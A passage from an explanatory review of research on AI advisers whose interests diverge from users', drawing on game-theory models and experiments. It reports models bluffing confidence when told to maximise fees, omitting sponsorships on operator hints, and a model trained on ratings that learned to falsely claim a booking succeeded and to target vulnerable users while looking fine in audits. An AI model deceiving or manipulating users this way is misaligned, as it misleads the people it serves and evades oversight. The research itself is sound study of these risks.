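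When users expect most tasks to be easy, the model also has equilibria in which they delegate regardless of what the adviser reports. If 80% of tasks were easy, for instance, the adviser would succeed at 78% of all tasks. That is above the threshold for delegating, so users would delegate even if the reports were uninformative.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the last round, a strategic adviser has no future fees to protect, so if users delegate only after reports of high confidence, it always reports high confidence. What it will report in the first round is less obvious, since a failed bluff might cost it the second fee.

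Honesty breaks down there too, as the example shows once advisers differ in ability. Half of all advisers are able and find 80% of tasks easy. The other half find 40% easy, so the average is still 60%. If users expect every first-round report to be honest, a high report raises the user's belief that the adviser is able from 50% to 67%, and a low report lowers it to 25%. If the delegated task fails, neither belief changes, because one easy task in ten fails anyway and the user attributes the failure to bad luck.

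A strategic adviser with a hard task therefore gains from bluffing. It earns 2 now and looks more able afterwards, even if it fails, whereas a truthful low report would earn nothing and make it look less able. Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium because users who expect honesty don't judge the adviser less able when it fails.

The first-round result depends on the assumption that, in the last round, the two sides do not settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both. Without this assumption, honest reporting is possible in the first round, but only where the adviser earns the same from either report.

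### What a bluff does to a reputation

Once users expect bluffs, a failure does count against the adviser. The table continues the example, assuming that half of all advisers are able and that every strategic adviser reports high confidence.

| Honest advisers | Chance of success after a high report | Belief in honesty after one failure | Chance of success after the next high report |
|---|---|---|---|
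| 90% | 0.86 | 61% | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 29% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.675 | no delegation | no delegation |

In the first row, the user delegates again after a failure because the next high confidence report still implies a chance of success above 0.7. Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation robust. A strategic adviser with a robust reputation bluffs on every hard task, since it still gets the next fee if it fails.

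The second row shows a fragile reputation, where one failure ends the relationship but a success preserves it. After a success, the belief that the adviser is able rises from 50% to 64%, while the belief that it is honest falls slightly, from 70% to 66%. The belief in its honesty falls because strategic advisers send more high reports than honest ones do, and a single success doesn't fully make up for that. In this example, reputations are fragile when between 25% and 78% of advisers are honest and robust above 78%.

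If a strategic adviser with a fragile reputation bluffs on a hard task, it earns the fee now but has a 70% chance of failing, which would lose it the next fee. A low report earns nothing now but secures the next fee, because only honest advisers send low reports when every strategic one bluffs. The adviser is therefore better off bluffing if it values the current fee at more than 70% of the next one. In general, this threshold equals the chance that a hard task fails.

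A more patient adviser still bluffs some of the time. If it never bluffed on hard tasks, users would again read failures as bad luck, which would make bluffing safe. Always bluffing would put its reputation at too much risk. In equilibrium, it bluffs just often enough that a user who has seen one failure is undecided about delegating again. If 70% of advisers are honest, the formula in Arghal and colleagues gives a bluffing rate of two thirds.

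The undecided user then forgives the failure some of the time. If the next fee is worth 1 to the adviser and the current fee is worth 0.5, a bluff earns 0.5 now. It succeeds 30% of the time, which secures the next fee and adds 0.3 on average. It fails 70% of the time, but if the user forgives about 29% of those failures, the adviser still earns the next fee often enough to add 0.2. The total is 1, the same as a low report earns, so the adviser has no reason to change how often it bluffs.

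In this equilibrium, making the adviser more patient leads users to forgive more often but doesn't reduce its bluffing. The adviser bluffs more when users trust it more. A patient adviser's bluffing rate is 29% when half of all advisers are honest, 67% when 70% are, and 100% once its reputation is robust. When more advisers are honest, failures look more innocent, and strategic advisers take advantage of this.

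The remaining category is an exposed reputation, which is lost when the adviser reports high confidence and the user delegates, even if the task succeeds. It doesn't arise in the example, but it can when users believe that advisers are mostly honest and rarely able. With the settings of the language-model test described below, suppose 85% of advisers are honest and only 2.5% are able. Honest advisers would then report high confidence on about a fifth of tasks, while strategic ones might do so on all of them. In that case, a high report alone cuts the user's belief that the adviser is honest from 85% to 55%, and a success raises it only to 78%. Bluffing now loses the adviser the next fee whether or not the task succeeds, so it will bluff every time only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

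Arghal and colleagues defend their two-round model by saying that, with more rounds, the second fee could stand for everything the adviser expects to earn later. But they prove their results only for two rounds. A user in a long relationship would see many outcomes, and the model doesn't cover how quickly these would expose a habitual bluffer.

### When an adviser hides what it can do

If the adviser reports low confidence, the user never sees how it would have performed. In the example, this discourages bluffing, because an adviser that admits a task is hard avoids a likely public failure. But the same lack of evidence can distort the advice of experts who care mainly about their reputation.

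*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an expert who recommends either a risky or a safe action. The client always follows safe advice, which reveals nothing about the expert. If the client follows risky advice, the result is a visible success or failure. Arghal and colleagues describe a 2015 paper by Camara and Dupuis in which such experts recommend inaction too often.

Making advice easier to use may not help clients. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models a case in which the outcome depends partly on how hard the client works to carry out the advice. If that work becomes easier, clients do more of it, and a failure is then stronger evidence about the expert. The expert may respond by withholding advice permanently, which leaves clients worse off than when the work was harder.

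*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that an expert's wish to look good now can destroy all the value of the relationship with customers. In its model, customers learn about a car mechanic only by hiring him, and his concern for his reputation can lead them to stop hiring him.

The adviser in the Confidence Game has less reason to under-report, because it loses a fee whenever the user declines to delegate. Under-reporting means giving a low report on an easy task, and this benefits the adviser only if users treat a low report at least as well as a high one. Honest advisers make it difficult for users to do so, because they report every easy task as easy. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting can matter in equilibrium only if users believe that fewer than half of all advisers are honest.

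In one example from the paper, 30% of advisers are honest, 70% are able, and the current fee is worth a third of the next one. Strategic advisers report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on 58% of hard ones. By the paper's formulas, the chance of success is then 61% after a low report and 53% after a high one. The user should delegate only when the chance of success is above 60%, so they delegate only after low reports. A strategic adviser with a hard task sometimes reports high confidence so that the user turns it down and never sees it fail.

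Users seem unlikely to learn to trust the assistant that says it will probably fail. That equilibrium is mathematically possible, but it requires users and strategic advisers to both reverse the usual meanings of two ordinary words. Inflated confidence seems the more practical concern.

### A language model in the adviser's place

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025 with freely downloadable weights. They told it the rules of the game, its chance of success on the current task (85% or 15%), and the user's beliefs about its honesty and ability. They also told it that it was able and strategic, that a strategic adviser's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. It had to estimate its earnings from each possible report before choosing one.

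The test paired each of 25 combinations of the user's beliefs with four levels of patience, with 20 answers per pairing for each kind of task, or 4,000 in all. The model had access to its true chance of success, so a false report could not be a mistake about its own ability.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and it bluffed in this way at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks, so nearly all the distortion was overstatement.

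The equilibrium predicts how often the model should bluff in each situation. The next table compares the average of the three patient settings with the one impatient setting, in which the current round carried 65% of the total weight.

| Reputation | Patient: model | Patient: equilibrium | Impatient: model | Impatient: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 59% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Fragile | 56% | 57% | 69% | 100% |
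| Too poor for delegation in equilibrium | 45% | no prediction | 53% | no prediction |

Although the model closely matches the theory overall for patient advisers with fragile reputations, its rates varied much less than predicted. Across the nine belief combinations in that group, they stayed between 52% and 62%, while the predicted rates range from 14% to 93%. The model's behaviour changed with impatience for fragile reputations, as the theory predicts, but it changed about as much for robust reputations, where the theory predicts no change.

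The model's earnings estimates suggest that it bluffed less than was in its interest because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how safe its reputation was. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When its reputation was robust, it would have earned the full next fee even after a failure, but on hard tasks it expected only 44% of that fee. Its choices were mostly sensible given its own estimates. When it expected the two reports to earn different amounts, it chose the more profitable one 95% of the time.

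A system trained on users' actual reactions might correct these errors and inflate its reports further, much as Ballyk's senders did better once they knew how receivers would react. This is a conjecture, because the test involved no training.

The 56% figure depends on the wording of the prompt. Arghal and colleagues tried several prompts, and those that told the model a strategic adviser's report need not match the truth produced bluffing rates from 56% to 86%. The main prompt, which made the model work out its earnings first, produced the lowest rate. When asked only for a report, the model responded to its own patience but hardly at all to how honest the user thought it was. When it also had to predict the user's reaction, it responded strongly to how honest the user thought it was and hardly at all to its patience.

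The explanation for the model's restraint also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked it to predict the user's reaction directly, the model earned 18% less than the best reports would have, mostly because it didn't act on its own predictions. So it isn't clear that mistaken beliefs about users generally explain the restraint.

The test therefore shows what one model does when assigned a strategic role, so it isn't evidence that ordinary chatbots inflate their confidence without such instructions. But an operator could write similar instructions into a system prompt, which users never see, and the test suggests that the exact wording would affect how misleading the reports became.

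### Confidence on real questions

In the main test, Arghal and colleagues told the model its chance of success, which a real adviser has to estimate. They therefore ran a second test with 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They asked the model to answer each question outside the game and state its confidence, and then asked the same question in the game's first round. This gave 1,088 pairs of answers.

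| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.90 or above | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but higher confidence explains only about a third of the increase. The rest came from a drop in accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues cannot explain. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers or removed the instruction to reason about the user. The extra demands of the game may have distracted the model from the mathematics. If so, that part of the gap would be weak evidence of strategic reporting.

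The reports lost information whether or not that explanation is right. A user needs the model to sound less sure when it is wrong than when it is right, and this difference was half as large in the game. The reports also became cruder, with 56% of those in the game exactly 1 even though the model could state any value from 0 to 1. When its plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time.

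That rate is close to the 62% the model produced with a similar prompt when it had information about its chances. But the comparison rests on 200 answers to 111 difficult questions, and a version closer to the main prompt gave 81%. The plain answers are also an imperfect measure of the model's knowledge, since it was overconfident before the game began.

### What the false reports cost the user

False confidence can harm both naive and sophisticated users. A naive user believes the AI's bluff and delegates a task that will probably fail. A sophisticated user avoids some of these mistakes but still cannot tell a bluff from an honest report of high confidence.

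In the worked example, a user who does every task themselves earns 5 per task. With honest reports, they would earn 6.2 on average, so honest advice is worth 1.2. If only 10% of advisers are honest and the strategic ones always report high confidence, a naive user delegates after every high report and earns 4.76, less than with no adviser. A sophisticated user ignores the reports and earns 5.

The naive user earns 1.44 less than with honest advice. Better judgement would recover only 0.24 of that. The other 1.2 is lost because the reports no longer show which tasks are easy. When 70% of advisers are honest, the naive and sceptical users both delegate after high reports and earn 5.72. This is 0.48 less than with fully honest advice, and scepticism recovers none of it.

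Arghal and colleagues make the same calculation with the language model's measured bluffing rates, assuming that the share of honest advisers matches the user's beliefs. A naive user loses 68% of the gains they would get from delegating to honest advisers. Of that loss, 71% comes from missing information that scepticism cannot recover, and 29% comes from believing the reports. The share due to missing information rises from 59% when users think that 10% of advisers are honest to 95% when they think that 90% are. With the prompt that produced the most misleading reports, the total loss was 85%.

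These figures assume a second round in which every strategic adviser reports high confidence. That is the best strategy in the model, but the experiment measured only the first round. This assumption puts 66% of the naive user's loss in the second round. The calculation also applies the bluffing rates of an able adviser to less able ones. When Arghal and colleagues checked a sample of situations, the AI bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it was less able, so the calculation probably overstates the loss somewhat.

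More capable advisers would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. If all advisers are strategic, a naive user who delegates after every high report does better than one with no adviser only if more than 64% of advisers are able. The loss is 562% of the gains from honest delegation if no advisers are able, and 36% if all are. The 562% figure is so large partly because honest advice is worth little when only one task in five is easy, while each bluff on a hard task wastes a fee and usually produces nothing. Even able advisers face some hard tasks and bluff on many of them.

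Knowing how the adviser reports can also hurt users who misjudge what kind of adviser they are likely to have. In one example in the paper, every adviser is able and strategic and bluffs on half of the hard tasks in the first round. The user understands the reporting rule but thinks that only half of all advisers are able, so they stop delegating to a useful adviser after one failure or one low report. A naive user keeps delegating after high reports and earns more over the two rounds. Averaged over the test's situations, naive users earned more when over 73% of advisers were able.

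Another option is to limit what the AI may do, whatever it reports. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who delegates treatment decisions to an AI system that may share the designer's aims or oppose them. If the designer doesn't know any bounds on a treatment's success rate, any gain in the best case requires an equal loss in the worst. So limiting the AI doesn't avoid the problem of not knowing whether it is honest.

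No people took part in Arghal and colleagues' tests. They modeled the user as a calculation that applies Bayes' rule perfectly, and they combined that calculation with the model's reports to get the welfare figures. The user cannot reward accurate reports the way a scoring rule would. They cite a pilot study of how people respond to uncertainty signals, but the assistant in that study followed a fixed reporting rule.

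Real users could fare better or worse than the calculated user. They may fail to notice inflated confidence, like most participants in the 2024 experiment on miscalibrated AI. They may also delegate less, which would protect them from bluffs but waste good advice. The calculated user considers only the current round, so it never delegates a task just to find out how good the adviser is. A person could first try the adviser on a few unimportant tasks, which would make it harder for the adviser to hide its failures.

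## How language models advise when their interests differ from the user's

In the Confidence Game, Arghal and colleagues told a language model to maximise its fees, and it overstated its confidence. An AI adviser can also distort its advice because training rewarded it for doing so, or even when it was neither instructed nor rewarded. How much it gains from distortion depends on how well it predicts the user's reaction, which is a separate skill.

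### Cheap talk with a language model as the adviser

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's role in Crawford and Sobel's game, the one behind the laptop example. They gave each model the state, the bias and the payoffs, and asked it for one short message to the user. They tested biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. In one version of the prompt they told the model to maximise its own payoff, in another they told it that accurate and honest communication is important, and in a third they did neither.

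The researchers first collected 12,000 messages, in a run planned in advance, from four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B). They then added four models that reason before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3) and some further prompts, bringing the total to 39,569 messages.

A program, not a person, received these messages. It learned to estimate the state from a message using samples of each model's messages paired with the true states. The information score is 0 if the messages reveal nothing about the state and 1 if they reveal it fully. The averages below leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

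| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information score in that equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As the theory predicts, the models revealed less information as the bias grew, but they still revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. They typically stated a number equal to the state plus the bias instead of naming a range. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference, so the models added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

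With a bias of 0.12, a laptop assistant that behaved this way would recommend spending $1,120 when a $1,000 laptop suits the user best. A user who follows the advice overspends by $120, which is less than the typical error of about $188 in the most informative equilibrium. If the user knows to subtract $120, they get almost exactly the right laptop, and the operator gains nothing from the exaggeration.

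These advisers are truthful only in the sense that their messages preserve the information. If "0.62" is meant as a report of the state, it is false when the state is 0.5. But the prompt didn't say what a number should mean, so "0.62" could also be an honest statement of what the adviser would like the user to choose.

An adviser whose user believes every number does best by adding its bias once. The models never saw how anyone reacted, so the test can't show whether they would have exaggerated more once users began to discount their reports. Vagueness wouldn't have helped the models here either. When a program already interprets the adviser's messages correctly, the adviser does best by revealing everything, because its own loss rises with the user's. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness benefits the adviser.

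Some of the models could produce the equilibrium messages when told how many intervals the equilibrium has. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models did so in 20% to 64%, and the four original models almost never did. These figures come from reading the messages directly, because the original program mistook "Interval 7" for the number 7.

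The hint may have helped the models recall a textbook formula. When the researchers specified more intervals than could fit on the scale, Gemini 3.5 Flash named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so more than 2% of the time.

### When some claims can be checked

Real advice often mixes claims the user could check with claims nobody can. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied this in games about job applications, insurance claims and used cars. A sender knows 12 or 24 attributes of, for example, a car. Half of them are verifiable, but the receiver can check only a few. The sender's score drops slightly for each attribute it mentions, and it is penalized if a check exposes a false claim. Language models played both roles, with their objectives stated in the prompts.

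The table shows how five models behaved as senders in the 12-attribute games. Omission is the share of attributes the sender didn't mention. Fabrication is the distance between the sender's claims and the truth on checkable attributes, and exaggeration is the same distance on uncheckable ones. Each attribute counts in proportion to its importance to the sender.

| Sender | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Average payoff |
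|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

GPT-5 mini earned as much as Grok while fabricating a fifth as much. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims and earned only 0.06 less than the highest-earning sender, but it left out about half of the important information. So a ban on false statements would have reduced these senders' earnings only slightly, as long as they could still withhold information.

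Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pairing, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply, though part of the rise may reflect the sender making more claims. When the receiver learned the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, fabrication largely disappeared, and the sender mentioned only favourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate without checks.

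Economic theory gives some reason to expect sellers to disclose even unfavorable facts. If sellers can freely state a car's mileage and buyers can confirm it, a missing figure suggests a high one, so every seller except the worst has a reason to state it. In these games, however, senders incurred a penalty for mentioning an attribute, so silence could mean either bad news or an attempt to avoid the penalty. In the 24-attribute games, senders left out at least half of what mattered to them. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, as receivers, valued the missing attributes at about the average they had been told to expect. These experiments don't show whether people would be more or less suspicious.

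### A hint from the operator

Operators might ask a shopping assistant to favour certain sellers, but they are unlikely to give it a payoff formula. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour a few sponsoring airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

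Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The models rarely lied about the flights, but they often left out information. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time when it brought up a sponsored flight after the user had asked for a different airline, and Claude 4.5 Opus failed to do so 98% of the time.

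The models don't seem to weigh the commission against the risk of losing the sale, as a strategic adviser in the theoretical sense would. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and varied the commission and the user's wealth for one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a commission of 1%, it recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by only a few points, and not always upwards. Wu and colleagues had also found that wealth mattered much more than commission. This looks less like maximising revenue than like following the operator's hint unless the user clearly can't afford the flight.

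The effect was also easy to remove. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message asking the model to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten models with freely downloadable weights, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without the table worked almost as well. An adviser pursuing commission would have had a reason to resist the request, but these models mostly followed the more specific instruction.

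That helps little if users don't know what to ask. When a system prompt instructed the same ten models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, 958 of 1,000 replies to a user in financial distress promoted one, by a keyword count. The flight percentages are less certain because they depend on which language model classifies the replies. When three different language models classified the same replies from the ten models, the original rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifier.

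### Distortion learned from users' ratings

A language model can learn to give distorted advice without anyone asking it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model to favor replies with good ratings over those with bad ones.

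In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error, so over a few rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. But it closely matches the definition of a strategic adviser, because training selected advice for its effect on what the user did.

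In a task modelled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant also learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice, so anyone checking a random sample of its conversations would see mostly good advice. Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed no change after training.

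Safeguards worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which is harder to object to than a lie. Disclosure rules had a similar effect on Grok, which shifted from fabricating information to omitting it.

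These results come from simulated users and fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so they don't show that commercial chatbots have learned the same tactics. Williams and colleagues argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users gave such ratings.

### Distortion without instructions or rewards

There is much less evidence that models distort advice spontaneously. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues set the bias to zero, every model reported the state exactly. Llama 3 8B gave mostly unproblematic advice before Williams and colleagues trained it on ratings, though it already tended to agree with users' political opinions. That tendency may not be spontaneous, since the model's developer had already trained it to give answers people approve of.

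Some cheap-talk prompts stated the model's payoff without instructing the model to maximise it. The model still exaggerated as if it had been instructed to, and a sentence about honesty didn't prevent this. So an operator might bias a model's advice just by describing how the operator earns its money, although this may be more likely in a game with explicit formulas than in an ordinary conversation.

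### How well models predict people

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well language models predict 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games. In one, a 20-round persuasion game, the seller learned each round whether a product was good and sent the buyer a message, and the buyer decided whether to pay a fixed price. The seller profited from every sale, whatever the quality. Language models played the sellers, under ordinary names such as Alice, and people played the buyers. In the other games, people divided a sum of money, haggled over a price or chose repeatedly between options such as cooperating and defecting.

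The researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an aligned version, which has been trained further, typically to give answers people approve of. Chatbots are aligned models. For each decision, the researchers showed both models the game so far and recorded the probability each gave to the person's options. The table shows the number of pairs in which each version predicted people better.

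| Game | First round: base / aligned | Later rounds: base / aligned | All rounds: base / aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 23 / 30 | 31 / 8 | 32 / 4 |
| Bargaining over a sum | 32 / 61 | 82 / 4 | 75 / 4 |
| Price negotiation | 33 / 39 | 56 / 1 | 25 / 1 |

Aligned models predicted people's choices better at the start of repeated games, but base models predicted them much better once the players had a history. Aligned models also did better on games played only once (57 pairs to 14) and on choices between lotteries (62 to 28). In the one-off games, their predictions were closer to the equilibrium, which is a fairly good guide to what people do there. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment pushes models towards predicting how people ought to behave. In repeated games, people also respond to past treatment, for example by retaliating or returning favours, and base models predict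 this better.

These counts don't show that either version predicts people well. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair if neither model's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's choices, or if either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers. Only 36 of the 120 pairs remained for the persuasion game as a whole. The models also had no chance to reason before predicting, and all of them had downloadable weights. A commercial system that reasons about its user before predicting might do better.

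### What a wrong picture of the user does to advice

Shapira and colleagues didn't test how prediction errors affect advice, but the laptop example suggests an answer. Suppose the operator wants the user to spend $100 too much, and the assistant expects the user to knock some amount off whatever it suggests. It then adds that amount to its suggestion, on top of the $100. The result is:

user's overspending = $100 + expected discount − actual discount

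If the assistant expects the user to discount its advice by $100 and the user does, the user overspends by $100, as the operator intended. If the user instead trusts the assistant completely, the overspending doubles to $200. If the assistant expects trust but the user subtracts $100, the user buys exactly the right laptop. The assistant therefore does more harm than intended when it overestimates the user's scepticism, and less when it underestimates it. A helpful adviser isn't trying to make the user overspend, so a wrong estimate in either direction leaves the user with the wrong laptop.

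Overestimating scepticism can have the opposite effect when the adviser cannot adjust the strength of its message. The model in the Confidence Game also overestimated scepticism, but it could only choose whether to bluff, so it bluffed less.

It isn't clear whether chatbots tend to treat users as more calculating or more trusting than they are. The aligned models leaned towards equilibrium, which suggests that they might treat users as too calculating. In a single round of the persuasion game, for example, the buyer ignores the seller in equilibrium. But the models in the cheap-talk test added the bias only once, as if users would believe them. If the results from repeated games carry over, both errors should grow over a long relationship, as users respond to how the adviser has treated them.

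Training on users' actual reactions can avoid much of this difficulty. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model learned from the ratings which users would reward bad advice, so it didn't need a theory to identify them.

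## What people assume about an AI's motives and reasoning

An AI adviser and its user each do better when they can predict the other. How the user should respond to a recommendation depends on what they believe about the AI's goals and about how well it reasons.

Suppose a user is choosing between two options that look equally good, and an AI recommends one. If the AI shares the user's aims, its recommendation has a 70% chance of being right. If there is a 50% chance that the AI pushes one option regardless of the facts, that figure falls to 60%. A well-meaning AI that was right only 60% of the time would be just as useful, so for a single recommendation the user doesn't need to know whether to doubt the AI's motives or its accuracy.

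The difference between an AI's motives and its reasoning matters once the user sees a series of recommendations or has to guess what the AI will do next. Good reasoning makes a well-meaning adviser more useful, but it makes an adviser with other aims better at misleading people.

### A coloured pot and a possibly biased adviser

Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, designed a game that gives users reason for both doubts. A computer picks a blue pot or a red pot with equal probability and keeps it for the whole game. The blue pot holds three blue balls and two red ones, and the red pot holds three red and two blue. In each round, the adviser sees three balls drawn at random, each returned to the pot before the next draw, and sends the guesser a hint, "blue" or "red". The guesser then names a colour. Neither learns the answer until the end.

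An unbiased adviser earns points when the guesser is right. A blue-biased adviser earns points whenever the guesser says blue, and a red-biased one whenever the guesser says red. The guesser doesn't know which type the adviser is, but does know the chance that it is unbiased (50% or 80%, depending on the session) and that the two biases are equally likely.

If hints are the guesser's only information, the guesser should always follow them. Kamijo and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium, apart from those in which hints mean nothing or "blue" means red. In this equilibrium, biased advisers always name their own colour, and unbiased ones name the colour their draws so far favour. A biased adviser's hint is right half the time, so even a small chance that the adviser is unbiased makes the hint worth following.

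When an adviser keeps repeating a hint, the guesser has more reason to doubt its motives but also more reason to follow the hint. If half of all advisers are unbiased, the first hint is right 57% of the time. Once the adviser has said red ten times in a row, the chance that it is unbiased falls from 50% to 35%, because a red-biased adviser would say exactly that. But the chance that the pot is red rises to 64%, because an unbiased adviser would rarely say red ten times about a blue pot.

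In equilibrium, only unbiased advisers change their hints, so a change of hint removes the doubt about the adviser's motives. It also shows that the evidence is finely balanced. An adviser that says red in the first round and blue in the second must have drawn two red balls and one blue, then three blue (assuming that it repeats its last hint when the draws are tied). With four blue balls and two red in total, the blue pot is 69% likely, so the guesser should follow the new hint too.

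This equilibrium can fail to hold if guessers also draw balls of their own. When half of all advisers are unbiased, a guesser who hears "red" but draws a blue ball should put the chance that the pot is red at only 47%, and so guess blue. In theory, then, people should resist advice only when they have evidence of their own to check it against.

### Why guessers resisted both repetition and revision

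The researchers ran the game online with 262 students at Waseda University in Japan. When the advisers were humans who might be biased and the guessers had no draws of their own, guessers followed the hint about 75% of the time. They would have done better by always following the hints, which were right 60% of the time, while their guesses were right 53% of the time.

Guessers distrusted both changed hints and repeated ones. A change of hint cut the odds that the guesser would follow it by 57%, so someone who would otherwise follow it 75% of the time would do so about 56% of the time. Each further repetition of the same hint cut the odds by 22%. By these estimates, guessers trusted the fifth identical hint in a row slightly less than a changed hint.

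Another group of guessers knew that their adviser was unbiased. They still resisted changes in the advice, but repeating it no longer made them less likely to follow it. This suggests that people see repetition as a sign of bad motives and revision as a sign of poor knowledge.

Guessers who drew their own balls judged a hint mostly by whether it agreed with what they had seen. They followed hints about as often as other guessers but were better at rejecting wrong ones, and there was no sign that they guessed worse.

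Distrust of repetition probably did the guessers less harm than the equilibrium implies, because the human advisers didn't use their information well. In 89.5% of cases, unbiased advisers named the colour that was more common in the latest three draws and ignored the earlier ones. Advisers who did this would seldom give the same hint ten times in a row. If biased advisers always named their own colour, ten red hints in a row would almost certainly come from a biased adviser, and the chance of a red pot would be only 51%. Kamijo and colleagues are right that the guesser should still follow the hint, but the guesser would gain very little by doing so.

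The biased advisers changed their hints an average of 2.9 times in ten rounds and the unbiased ones 3.7 times, a difference that could be chance. Changes therefore revealed little about an adviser's motives, but each one raised guessers' stated belief that the adviser was unbiased by about 1.5 percentage points.

### Automated advisers in the same game

In some sessions, participants learned that an "AI (computer)" would give the hints. It came in the same three types as the human adviser, so participants knew that it might be biased. The instructions also explained that the blue and red types would name their own colour whatever they drew, while the unbiased type would name the more likely colour given all the draws so far. Every type had a 10% chance of sending the opposite colour instead.

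Guessers followed hints from automated advisers about 6 percentage points more often than hints from human advisers, though this gap could be due to chance (the standard error was 3.5 points). Most of the gap came from biased advisers, for whom it was 15 points, compared with 3 points for unbiased advisers.

In a study by Kamijo and colleagues, guessers followed a computer adviser more than a human one, although they trusted its motives less. After the game, they put the chance that an automated adviser was unbiased 5.6 points lower than for a human adviser with the same type and the same number of changes. This gives some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that people trust computers more because they think computers have no hidden agenda.

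One possible reason is that the instructions explained exactly how the automated advisers chose their hints, but only how the human advisers were rewarded. An unbiased computer that used all its draws was also a better adviser than most of the unbiased humans. The experiment can't separate these explanations from a general preference for machines, so it offers little guidance on chatbots whose rules users don't know.

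Automation did not remove the distrust either. When advisers changed their hints, possibly biased computers lost almost as much compliance as humans did. Each repetition reduced compliance only about a quarter as much for computers as for humans, but the computer games lasted 20 rounds instead of 10, so the comparison is less exact. The paper prints identical estimates for computers that were 50% and 80% likely to be unbiased, apparently by mistake, so readers can't tell whether a greater chance of bias made guessers warier.

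### Expecting the AI to choose as the user would

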